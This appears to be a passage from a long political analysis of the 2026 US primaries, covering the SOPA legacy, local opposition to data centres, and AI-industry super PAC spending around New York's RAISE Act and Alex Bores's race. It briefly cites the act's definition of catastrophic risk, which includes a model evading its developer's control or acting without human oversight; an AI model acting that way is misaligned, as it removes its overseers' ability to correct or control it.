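The result can change even if the group doesn't grow or care more. The blackout made people aware of the bills and gave them a way to ask where their representative stood, as scorecards and canvassers do for longer-established groups. This works in general elections as well as primaries, and it put members in competitive seats under the same pressure as those in safe ones.

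Benkler and colleagues warn that the episode may not be repeatable. The subject fascinated people who were good at organising online, and they only had to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one because a bill can fail at many points in Congress. Opponents of fracking needed a new law and did not get one. The SOPA protesters could also use some of the most visited sites in the world, an advantage few groups have.

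The result held once candidates took office. Congress did not seriously consider requiring internet providers to block foreign pirate sites from 2012 until January 2025, according to Van der Sar, in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. No general election changed this, because neither party had come out in favor of blocking and voters had no reason to reopen the issue.

The idea has since returned in a narrower form. In September 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, a Democrat who had fought SOPA, introduced the DEFEND IP Act with Republican and Democratic colleagues, including Blackburn, now a senator. According to Lofgren's announcement, *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), only a US court could order a site blocked under the bill, and internet companies could choose how to comply. Earlier efforts failed, according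 to the announcement, because they lacked due process and threatened free speech, so the 2012 protest still shaped what the sponsors thought they could propose.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued against the DEFEND IP Act in Trendacosta (2026), *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, warned that a competing bill by Representative Darrell Issa of California could let one court cut off a site worldwide. Issa and Senator Thom Tillis, one of the DEFEND IP Act's sponsors, are both retiring, so neither will face another primary.

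## Data centres in the 2026 primaries

Data centres became a serious issue in both parties' primaries, which online piracy never did. A data centre is a large warehouse full of computer servers that run parts of the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Few people had heard of them in 2024. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on them in the United States in 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

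### Why neighbours object

Many complaints are about electricity. Data centres use so much of it that the grid needs upgrading, and households fear that the cost will be added to their bills. Water is another worry, especially in dry states. Levy reports that New Mexico, which is in drought, approved well permits to supply millions of gallons to a single complex. Developers also want large tracts of land, often farmland, and neighbours dislike the noise and the high-voltage lines.

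Tax breaks add to the resentment because the buildings employ few people once they are running. Hillsboro, a centre of Oregon's technology industry, gives its data centres about $85 million a year in tax breaks, according to Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026).

Supporters point to the money data centres bring in. Data centres provide 30% of general fund revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has cut its residential property tax rate as a result. Building trades unions want the construction jobs and often send members to council meetings to answer complaints. President Trump regards data centres as essential to competing with China, and said in August that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse them.

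Fortune (2026) called the dispute one of the few modern issues to cut across party, demographics and geography. Unlike cryptocurrency, data centres need specific sites, and local officials usually have to rezone land or grant a tax break for each one. This helps a motivated minority, because a challenger can point to a specific vote when campaigning among people who live near the site.

### A forerunner in Virginia

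In 2022 Ann Wheeler, the top elected official in Prince William County, Virginia, led the county board majority that rezoned more than 2,000 acres of farmland for data centres. The plan, the Prince William Digital Gateway, caused one of northern Virginia's biggest land-use disputes in decades. In June 2023 Deshundra Jefferson, a political newcomer who opposed the plan, beat Wheeler in the Democratic primary, according to WTVR's *Backlash to data centers prompts political upset in northern Virginia*.

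Jefferson argued that the county was undertaxing the companies. She also said many voters saw the dispute as a sign that the government listened to corporations more than to citizens, so some of her support may have come from people with a wider grievance. The Republican nominee, Jeanine Lawson, also opposed data centres, so whoever won in November would be more sceptical of them than Wheeler.

### Oregon: union money and data centre advertisements

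Oregon State Senator Janeen Sollman, a Democrat from Hillsboro, lost her primary in May 2026 to Myrna Muñoz, a state employee and democratic socialist, 51.7% to 46.1%. Sollman was the first Democratic legislator in the state to lose a primary since 2018. Muñoz led by nearly 800 votes, so Sollman would have won if about 400 of Muñoz's supporters, or one in 18, had voted for her instead.

Sollman largely blamed her defeat on her 2025 vote against a strike pay bill, according to *What does the primary's biggest legislative upset say* (VanderHart, 2026). The bill made Oregon the only state to give unemployment pay to striking public employees. She said labour groups had explicitly threatened to retaliate. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) then gave Muñoz, who is a member, about $150,000 and sent nearly 100 volunteers to knock on doors. The state's largest teachers' union, angry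 about a school funding proposal, gave more than $76,000, much of it as paid canvassing.

Yet voters did not seem to care about strike pay. Sollman told Willamette Week that she had knocked on 2,700 doors and no voter had asked about that vote or school funding. They asked, "Why do you love data centers?" Muñoz had campaigned mainly against data centres, and one of her advertisements on the subject appeared half a million times in the five weeks before the election.

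Sollman's record on data centres was mixed. She sponsored a bill to open 1,700 acres near Hillsboro to development, an area later cut to 373 acres. The bill would have allowed some new data centres, but only as part of another facility, and she eventually withdrew it. She had also supported legislation to hold data centres accountable for their energy use. The Oregon League of Conservation Voters scored her 91% in 2025 but spent $50,000 against her in 2026, citing the land bill as one reason.

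These accounts are compatible. The strike-pay vote can explain why the unions wanted Sollman out, and data centres can explain why union canvassers found voters receptive. Muñoz might have had too little money and too few volunteers to reach enough voters without the unions, which would have needed another equally effective message if data centres had not been an issue. Only about 400 votes had to change to alter the result, so either factor could have been decisive.

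Cryptocurrency groups had also run advertisements that left out their own issue, but in Oregon the unions supplied volunteers as well as money, and local people were independently protesting about data centres. Dozens of residents crowded Hillsboro's City Hall twice soon after the primary.

Other races help somewhat to separate the explanations. State Representative Daniel Nguyen, a Portland Democrat who voted for strike pay and kept the SEIU's support, won more than 72% of the vote against a challenger backed by the teachers' union. This suggests that the SEIU's choice mattered, although Nguyen's district and record differ from Sollman's in other ways. Several of the groups that opposed Sollman had also helped to unseat a Democratic senator in 2018, before data centres became a major issue.

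Tammy Carpenter won an open state House seat in the same county as Sollman's district after campaigning against data centres. Because there was no incumbent to punish over strike pay, her win is better evidence that the issue itself attracted votes. But Carpenter was also the candidate of the organised left, which may be why her supporters chose her.

### Utah: the president of the Senate

J. Stuart Adams, the president of Utah's Senate, chaired the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that cleared the way for the Stratos data centre project in Box Elder County and limited its taxes. County commissioners approved two resolutions for the project on May 4, and some of them faced primaries of their own in June. One commissioner told KSL that Stratos seemed to be the main thing voters asked him about.

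Adams lost his Republican primary in June to Stephanie Hollist, a former university lawyer. Mason Hughes, whose firm knocked on doors for Hollist, said in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that voters had mostly asked what kind of Republican she was. After news broke of the authority's role in Stratos, he said, they wanted to know whether the candidates were corrupt. Newspapers had reported that Adams and committees he controlled took donations from people with business before the authority. Adams said that no donation was connected to the data centre.

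The change in voters' questions is good evidence that Stratos hurt Adams, because it happened during the campaign, with the same candidates. But Hughes was working for the winner. The project may also have hurt Adams by making the donations look worse, in which case some voters would have objected more to Adams's conduct than to a data centre.

Adams helped win the project's approval and later took credit for reducing its size. Spencer Stokes, a lobbyist and political consultant, thought this was probably too late.

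Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, did not oppose the project and won. The development authority and the county commission had approved it, so opponents could not use a vote on Stratos against him. The contrast suggests that voters punished Adams for approving the project but did not require every politician to condemn it. Liban Mohamed's loss in Utah's 1st congressional district supports this interpretation, since he had campaigned for a crackdown on data centres.

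### Michigan: at least 14 wins

At least 14 opponents of data centres beat candidates who supported them in Michigan's primaries on August 4, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. The winners included candidates from both parties and were running for offices ranging from local posts to the US Senate.

- In the Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed narrowly beat Representative Haley Stevens. He wanted state and local moratoriums, or temporary bans on building new data centres, until Congress passed national protections. Stevens did not support them.
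- In the 7th congressional district, around Lansing, William Lawrence beat two better-funded and more moderate Democrats. Lawrence, who co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, called for a national moratorium.
- Chris Gilmer-Hill, an environmental campaigner, won a four-way Democratic primary for the state House against an incumbent who had voted for data centre tax breaks in 2024.
- Steve Carra, a Republican state representative and critic of data centres, kept his nomination although groups tied to a utility, Consumers Energy, spent nearly $300,000 to remove him.

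Joanna Whaley's campaign shows how a local protest can become a primary campaign. Whaley, a pastor running for the state House, helped organise hundreds of people to protest against a proposed 26-megawatt data centre in Allen Park, a working-class suburb of Detroit, and to attend city meetings about it. City leaders voted the project down, and Whaley won her primary against a supporter of data centres from a well-known local political family. The meetings were the kind of action Hill describes, which takes time and effort, and they also gave Whaley volunteers and a success to campaign on.

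The total of 14 is hard to interpret without knowing how many opponents of data centres lost to supporters. Fourteen wins and no losses would be striking, since 14 coin tosses all come up heads about once in 16,000 tries, but 14 wins and 14 losses would not suggest any advantage for opponents. The total also depends on who counts as a supporter. Lawrence's two rivals wanted environmental protections and said communities should decide whether to accept data centres. He called that position effectively pro-data centre, arguing that a small township cannot afford to fight a large company in court.

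Many of the Democratic winners were also the more left-wing candidates in their races, so voters could have chosen them for reasons other than data centres. According to Keith (2026), *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, data centres were not the centrepiece of El-Sayed's campaign, though they fitted his attacks on corporate money in politics.

The evidence is stronger for Lawrence. His first television advertisement was about data centres, according to Cama and Crampton (2026) in *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries*. He told Keith that he had not expected them to be part of the campaign, but that developers had proposed four in the district since he announced his candidacy and voters kept raising the subject. Carra's win is also informative because he is a Republican, so enthusiasm for the Democratic left cannot explain it.

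Kansas voted on the same day, with mixed results. Cindy Holscher, a state senator who had first welcomed data centres and then called for a statewide moratorium, won the Democratic nomination for governor. Ty Masterson easily won the Republican nomination, although his opponents had attacked him for supporting tax incentives for data centres.

### Wyoming: one win and many losses

Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, won the Republican primary for the state's only US House seat on August 18. He had promised in advertisements to "stop data centers" and called for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. This put him at odds with Trump and with the state's coal industry, which expects data centres to increase demand for coal power. *Coal Industry Frustrated With GOP Candidates Who Want To Kill Data Centers* (McFarland, 2026) quotes the head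 of the Wyoming Mining Association complaining that politicians claimed to support coal while trying to stop its customers.

Gray won with 25.4% of the vote in a field of nine, and Steve Friess, a businessman and philanthropist, had 20.4%. Gray received 31,222 votes and Friess 25,054, according to SweetwaterNOW's *Hageman and Gray Receive GOP Nominations for Congress*. Friess would have won if one in ten of Gray's voters had chosen him instead, so a small minority of voters could have decided the race.

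It is less clear that opponents of data centres were that motivated minority. Gray was well known after ten years in state politics. He lent his campaign about $1.38 million, and a committee funded entirely by his father attacked Friess repeatedly (McFarland 2026, *Chuck Gray Fends Off Eight Other Republicans To Win U.S. House Nomination*). Gray was also not the only critic of data centres in the race. Reid Rasner, who had urged pro-business development in June, was promising a five-year moratorium by August (Bleizeffer 2026, *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?*), but he got only 8.8% of the vote.

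The results around Cheyenne, where developers may build 40 to 70 new facilities, are the best evidence that voters did not simply revolt against data centres. Bleizeffer found that none of the candidates who advanced for three city council seats expressly opposed data centres, while several who wanted a moratorium were eliminated. An outspoken opponent came fifth in a county commission primary with three places. Four Republican state representatives from Cheyenne who opposed data centres or wanted tighter rules lost their primaries. In the Republican primary for governor, Brent Bien promised a moratorium and lost to Eric Barlow, who wanted "responsible development".

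Opponents of data centres did not do best in Cheyenne, although that would be expected if the people who live near data centres care most about them. Perhaps residents there see more of the jobs and tax revenue, or opponents split their votes among many candidates. Local factors also matter more in small races. A large number of proposed projects does not by itself give opponents enough votes to win a primary.

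### The mood against incumbents

Incumbents had a bad year in 2026, so Sollman and Adams might have lost anyway. Two other Republican legislators in Utah lost on the same day as Adams. One of them, Senator Dan McCay, lost to Doug Fiefia, a sponsor of AI legislation. McCay blamed petrol and grocery prices and pointed to the dozens of legislators in Republican states who had already lost. Utah voters had also felt ignored for years. In a 2024 survey by the Utah Foundation, a research group, 71% agreed that the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the will of the people.

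Stokes thought the three Utah incumbents lost for different reasons: Adams over data centres, McCay over a plan to change the state flag, and Representative Trevor Lee over his outspokenness on immigration and LGBTQ issues. These issues could plausibly have combined with a general mood against incumbents, because voters already inclined to remove an incumbent look for a reason, and a data centre approved over local objections is an easy one to explain.

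Three of the best-known wins by opponents of data centres came in primaries with no incumbent, so a general dislike of incumbents can't explain all of their wins.

| Primary | Winner | Incumbent in the primary? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Senate, Hillsboro (D) | Myrna Muñoz | Yes | Union money and canvassers |
| Utah Senate president's seat (R) | Stephanie Hollist | Yes | Donations to Adams, his long tenure, living costs |
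| Michigan, US Senate (D) | Abdul El-Sayed | No | Wider populist campaign |
| Michigan, 7th US House district (D) | William Lawrence | No | Two moderate rivals split the vote |
| Wyoming, US House (R) | Chuck Gray | No | Name recognition, family money, divided field |

If voters only wanted to remove incumbents, they would have removed critics of data centres as readily as supporters. Carra survived in Michigan, but the four Cheyenne representatives did not. In Oregon, Nguyen won easily and Sollman was the first Democratic legislator to lose a primary in eight years, so anti-incumbent feeling looks too weak there to be the main cause of Sollman's defeat. It looks much stronger in Utah, where both that feeling and data centres probably contributed to Adams's defeat.

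### What happened in November

Two of these primary winners ran for safe seats. Koshmrl (2026) reported in *Voters send Chuck Gray to represent Wyoming in the US House* that Gray beat the Democrat Lisa Kinney. Wyoming has not elected a Democrat to Congress since 1976, so the result is little evidence of voters' views on data centres. In Muñoz's seat, registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans by over 11,000.

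Lawrence had a much harder race. He beat the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, in a district that the Associated Press called a battleground (*Democrat William Lawrence wins election to U.S. House*, 2026). Lawrence had described himself as a democratic socialist, so he risked the penalty that Hall found for extreme nominees. His support for a national moratorium evidently did not prevent him from winning.

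It is unclear whether the data centre issue helped Lawrence. After the election he said voters had given him a mandate on housing, health care and rising costs, according to WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026). Democrats also won across the country that night, including in places where nobody had made data centres the main issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) attributes more to the issue. Newsweek had rated members of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". This figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 80% were boosters, a random 15 would include about 12. Newsweek's ratings also show that party predicts a member's position on data centres, so a bad year for Republicans would remove many supporters of data centres even if no voter cared about the issue.

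Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, according to the same report. Many advertisements tied them to electricity prices, which far more people care about.

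### Who changed position

It was at least as common for politicians to change their position on data centres as to be replaced. Gray was one who changed. In 2021, as a state legislator, he helped defeat an attempt to end Wyoming's sales tax exemption for data centres. He told McFarland that nobody knew at the time how much power and water AI would need.

| Politician | Earlier position | Later position | When | Result |
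|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Gray (R), Wyoming | Helped keep the tax exemption | Wanted a federal ban | Before the primary | Won the primary and the seat |
| Cindy Holscher (D), Kansas | Welcomed data centres | Wanted a statewide moratorium | Before the primary | Won the nomination |
| Greg Abbott (R), Texas | Promoted the state as a centre of AI | Wanted rural limits and an end to tax breaks | After the primary | Lost in November |
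| Josh Shapiro (D), Pennsylvania | Courted developers | Imposed new rules | After the primary | Won in November |
| David Crowley (D), Wisconsin | Opposed any moratorium | Supported one | After the primary | Won in November |

Fear of a primary challenge cannot explain why Abbott, Shapiro and Crowley changed their positions, because all three had already won their nominations. Each was facing attacks from the other party's nominee. Shapiro's Republican opponent accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy had also won the Republican nomination for governor when he called for a moratorium in August. His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, who went on to win the election, had proposed a conditional moratorium a month earlier.

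In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, campaigned for the Democratic nomination on a full moratorium on data centres and was the candidate most identified with the policy. Polls shortly before the vote had her ahead, but David Crowley beat her. His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, then ran advertisements calling him "data center David Crowley", and Crowley came out in favour of a moratorium to help him win the general election.

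A few politicians instead softened their opposition to data centres. Angelita Morillo, a progressive member of Portland's city council, had written that data centres would come to the city "over my dead body". By June 2026 she was promising a public process and asking for evidence that a project would benefit the public.

Changing course did not help Sollman or Adams. Sollman withdrew her land bill and Adams claimed credit for shrinking Stratos, but opponents could still campaign on their original actions. Crowley and Holscher had less to undo, because a candidate can replace an earlier statement more easily than undo the approval of a project that residents can see being built.

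### A minority or a majority?

People who voted on the issue of data centres in the primaries mostly shared the wider public's support for stricter rules. About seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own area. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, count 44 of 47 approved and calculate that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast favoured restrictions. The national figure would probably be lower, because people in these communities cared enough to get a measure on the ballot.

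As with gay marriage in the mid-2000s, a majority mildly agreed with the motivated minority. The formula for a politician's electoral gain can show how much that agreement matters. Suppose 5% of voters oppose data centres with an intensity of 5, and everyone else has an intensity of 0.2.

| Share of all voters who oppose data centres | Committed 5% | Other opponents | Supporters | Net strength of opposition |
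|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

The committed group would be strong enough to matter whether or not most voters agreed with it, but its pressure is twice as great when they do. In that case the general election adds to the pressure, as it did on Abbott and Crowley, whereas it worked against Harris's fracking pledge.

Voters mainly overruled party leaders, developers and building trades unions, who had more access to officials than they did. Before 2026 a politician could approve a data centre with little risk, because most opponents did not vote on the issue. The primaries in Oregon, Utah and Michigan made the risk of approving one clearer to other politicians.

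People who do not want a data centre nearby may still oppose a moratorium, because they may be happy for another town to have the data centre or may prefer higher taxes on the companies to a ban. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whom the monitoring project Data Center Watch had tracked by early November, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, but only 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Activists may be more likely than most voters to support a moratorium. Candidates such as Lawrence won while supporting one, but Hong, Bien and the Cheyenne council candidates lost.

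## AI safety laws and AI industry money in the 2026 primaries

Unlike a contested data centre, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models isn't tied to a particular place, and few voters would notice whether a company obeyed it. Yet the AI industry's most expensive political fight of 2026 was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written such a law and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

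### What the RAISE Act requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), these companies must:

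- publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours, or to the police or another authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months.

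A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The state attorney general can sue companies that break these rules, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute book entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

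Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly and a former computer engineer, had wanted more. The New York State Assembly bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), lists him as first sponsor and Micah Lasher, another Assembly Democrat, as second.

| | Bores and Lasher's bill, 2025 | Law as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
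| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Companies may not deploy them | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to accept the weaker version, which was closer to California's law. She signed the act in December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

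### Who pays for each side

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national AI standard that would replace state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. The network works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

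Estimates of how much the network has raised vary. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, put the total above $75 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The network's figure may include money that does not appear in the super PACs' federal filings.

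Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to support AI safeguards and to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Its allied super PACs are Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither donation may be used to influence a candidate's election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

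The restriction on Anthropic's money may have less effect than it seems, because a group with $40 million set aside for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Carson told CNBC that these other donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

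The two networks' policies are closer than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online, and Leading the Future supports the final version of the RAISE Act. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Public First Action defends state laws, but Carson accepts that Congress could override them with a comprehensive federal law.

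### The race in New York's 12th district

In October 2025, Bores entered the race to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and is so Democratic that the primary winner would very probably win the seat.

Leading the Future soon began attacking Bores, arguing in one early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By early March the network had spent $1.95 million against him, and Public First's network had spent about $600,000 supporting him. *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported that each side then gave the site a poll that supported its own account of the race.

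| Candidate | Public First's March poll | Leading the Future's March poll | Result on 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | About 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | Distant third |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Lower |

A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11%, which makes Leading the Future's figure for him more believable than Public First's.

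Bores's supporters attribute his rise to the attacks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had carried Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". This is plausible because the attacks made a little-known state legislator a national figure and gave him a simple story about billionaires trying to stop him.

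But Lasher gained more than Bores in the same polls, although neither AI network spent heavily for or against him. Lasher gained 33 points and Bores 24 in Leading the Future's polling, and 20 and 15 in Public First's. Much of Bores's rise may therefore have been the usual movement of undecided voters towards the two strongest candidates.

Rivals also attacked Bores over the AI money supporting him. Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Newsday (2026). Leading the Future, which had started the spending, called Bores the only candidate who was bought and paid for.

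Lasher won by about four points. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

### Adding up the money

Published totals for AI spending on the race range from $15 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they come from different dates and include different groups. Newsday's pre-vote figures were $7.6 million against Bores and over $10 million for him. The later figures below come mostly from federal filings.

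| Spender | Aim | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8.1 million |
| Public First's network | Elect Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| All AI and tech groups, including these three | Both | Over $29 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | Elect Lasher | $10 million |
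| All outside groups | Various | Over $40 million |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First's network. Sataua puts Public First's share at about $15 million, which is consistent with WYSU's total of more than $23 million for groups linked to the two companies. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for Bores is probably Public First's $15 million plus Larsen's money. Bores said after the vote that his opponents had spent over $10 million, but that is closer to the amount he said they had pledged than to what they reported spending.

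Bores therefore had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Including Bloomberg's $10 million, about $18 million was spent to defeat Bores or elect Lasher, and between $16 million and $18 million to elect Bores. The outside money was nearly balanced, so it cannot easily explain the result.

### Why the race is a poor test of AI as a voting issue

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, so voters who wanted strict AI laws had no strong reason to reject him in favour of Bores. Carson said before the vote that his group wanted Bores to win but also thought Lasher was "very good on AI issues", and concluded, "We win either way."

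The Manhattan race did not test whether candidates' positions on AI affect votes, because no leading candidate opposed state AI laws. Voters were choosing between the lead author of one such law and its second sponsor, though some may have preferred Bores because the issue was so central to his campaign. At most, his 35% shows that many Democrats in one wealthy district found a candidate identified with AI regulation acceptable.

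Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, for whom he had once worked, endorsed him, as did Hochul and Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He campaigned on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics. He was already well ahead in prediction markets in March, before most of the AI money arrived.

Bores would have won if slightly more than one in twenty of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. The attack advertisements, the "civil war" charge and Bloomberg's money could each have changed that many votes.

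NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The network kept Bores out of Congress, but the man who will probably take the seat supports the same law. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When asked about it, co-leader Josh Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

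### Doug Fiefia's win in Utah

On the same day, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia beat State Senator Dan McCay in a Republican primary. Earlier in the year the White House had pressed Fiefia to drop a bill that would have required more openness from AI companies, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He publicly defied the administration and criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign.

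Fiefia's win is in one way more informative than Bores's loss. Republican primary voters have often punished politicians who broke with Trump, so Fiefia took a larger risk by resisting the White House over AI than Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, did. Fiefia's voters either agreed with him, did not know about the dispute, or did not care enough about it to choose McCay.

Fiefia told the Salt Lake Tribune that voters most often raised affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. Much of his AI work concerns children, and he said the subject "will always resonate with Utahns". Parents who have never heard of a frontier model may still worry about what a chatbot says to a teenager. Fiefia could therefore present AI regulation as child protection, which would be harder to do with the RAISE Act's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks.

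McCay's problems included the dispute over the state flag and his sponsorship of about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, which is outside his district. If he lost for these reasons, he would also have lost to a challenger with no record on AI. The result shows that Fiefia's position on AI did not stop him from winning, but it is little evidence that the position won him votes.

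### What the advertisements were about

The early attack on Bores was unusual because it discussed AI regulation. Leading the Future's advertisements more often left AI out, as in Illinois, where they were about fighting Trump. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would help to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

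Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used the same method in 2024. This method makes the advertisements nearly useless as evidence of what voters think about AI. The advertisement described Gober as a Trump supporter, and many of his voters would have chosen him on that basis regardless of who paid for it.

The method becomes riskier once voters learn who is paying. In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. People readily tell pollsters they dislike industry money, and the three-quarters must include many who would vote for their party's nominee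 anyway. The effect could be larger in a primary, where the candidates share a party label.

The spending behind Leading the Future's advertisements is also hard to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which paid for production, consulting and airtime. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained in May that this broke federal rules on disclosing who receives campaign money. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

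### Win rates and wagers

Most candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, two had elections still to come, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

The networks could have achieved win rates close to these without influencing anyone. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents. Incumbents rarely lose primaries, so a group that backed only incumbents would expect to do about as well as Leading the Future, whose candidates won 25 of the 26 primaries that had been decided.

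The results look much worse when measured by dollars instead of races, especially for Public First. CNBC reported that Public First had spent $20 million by the end of June. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of that went to the one race it lost. Together, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores's race.

White's *Election results*, which combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, shows the same gap. The super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), failed in four and had mixed results in four, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. They lost more often where they spent more, probably because they spent most where the outcome was in doubt.

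### Retreat in the general election

The networks became much more careful after June. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the November election, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million in cash. Public First's network had spent $1.1 million, all in the last few days.

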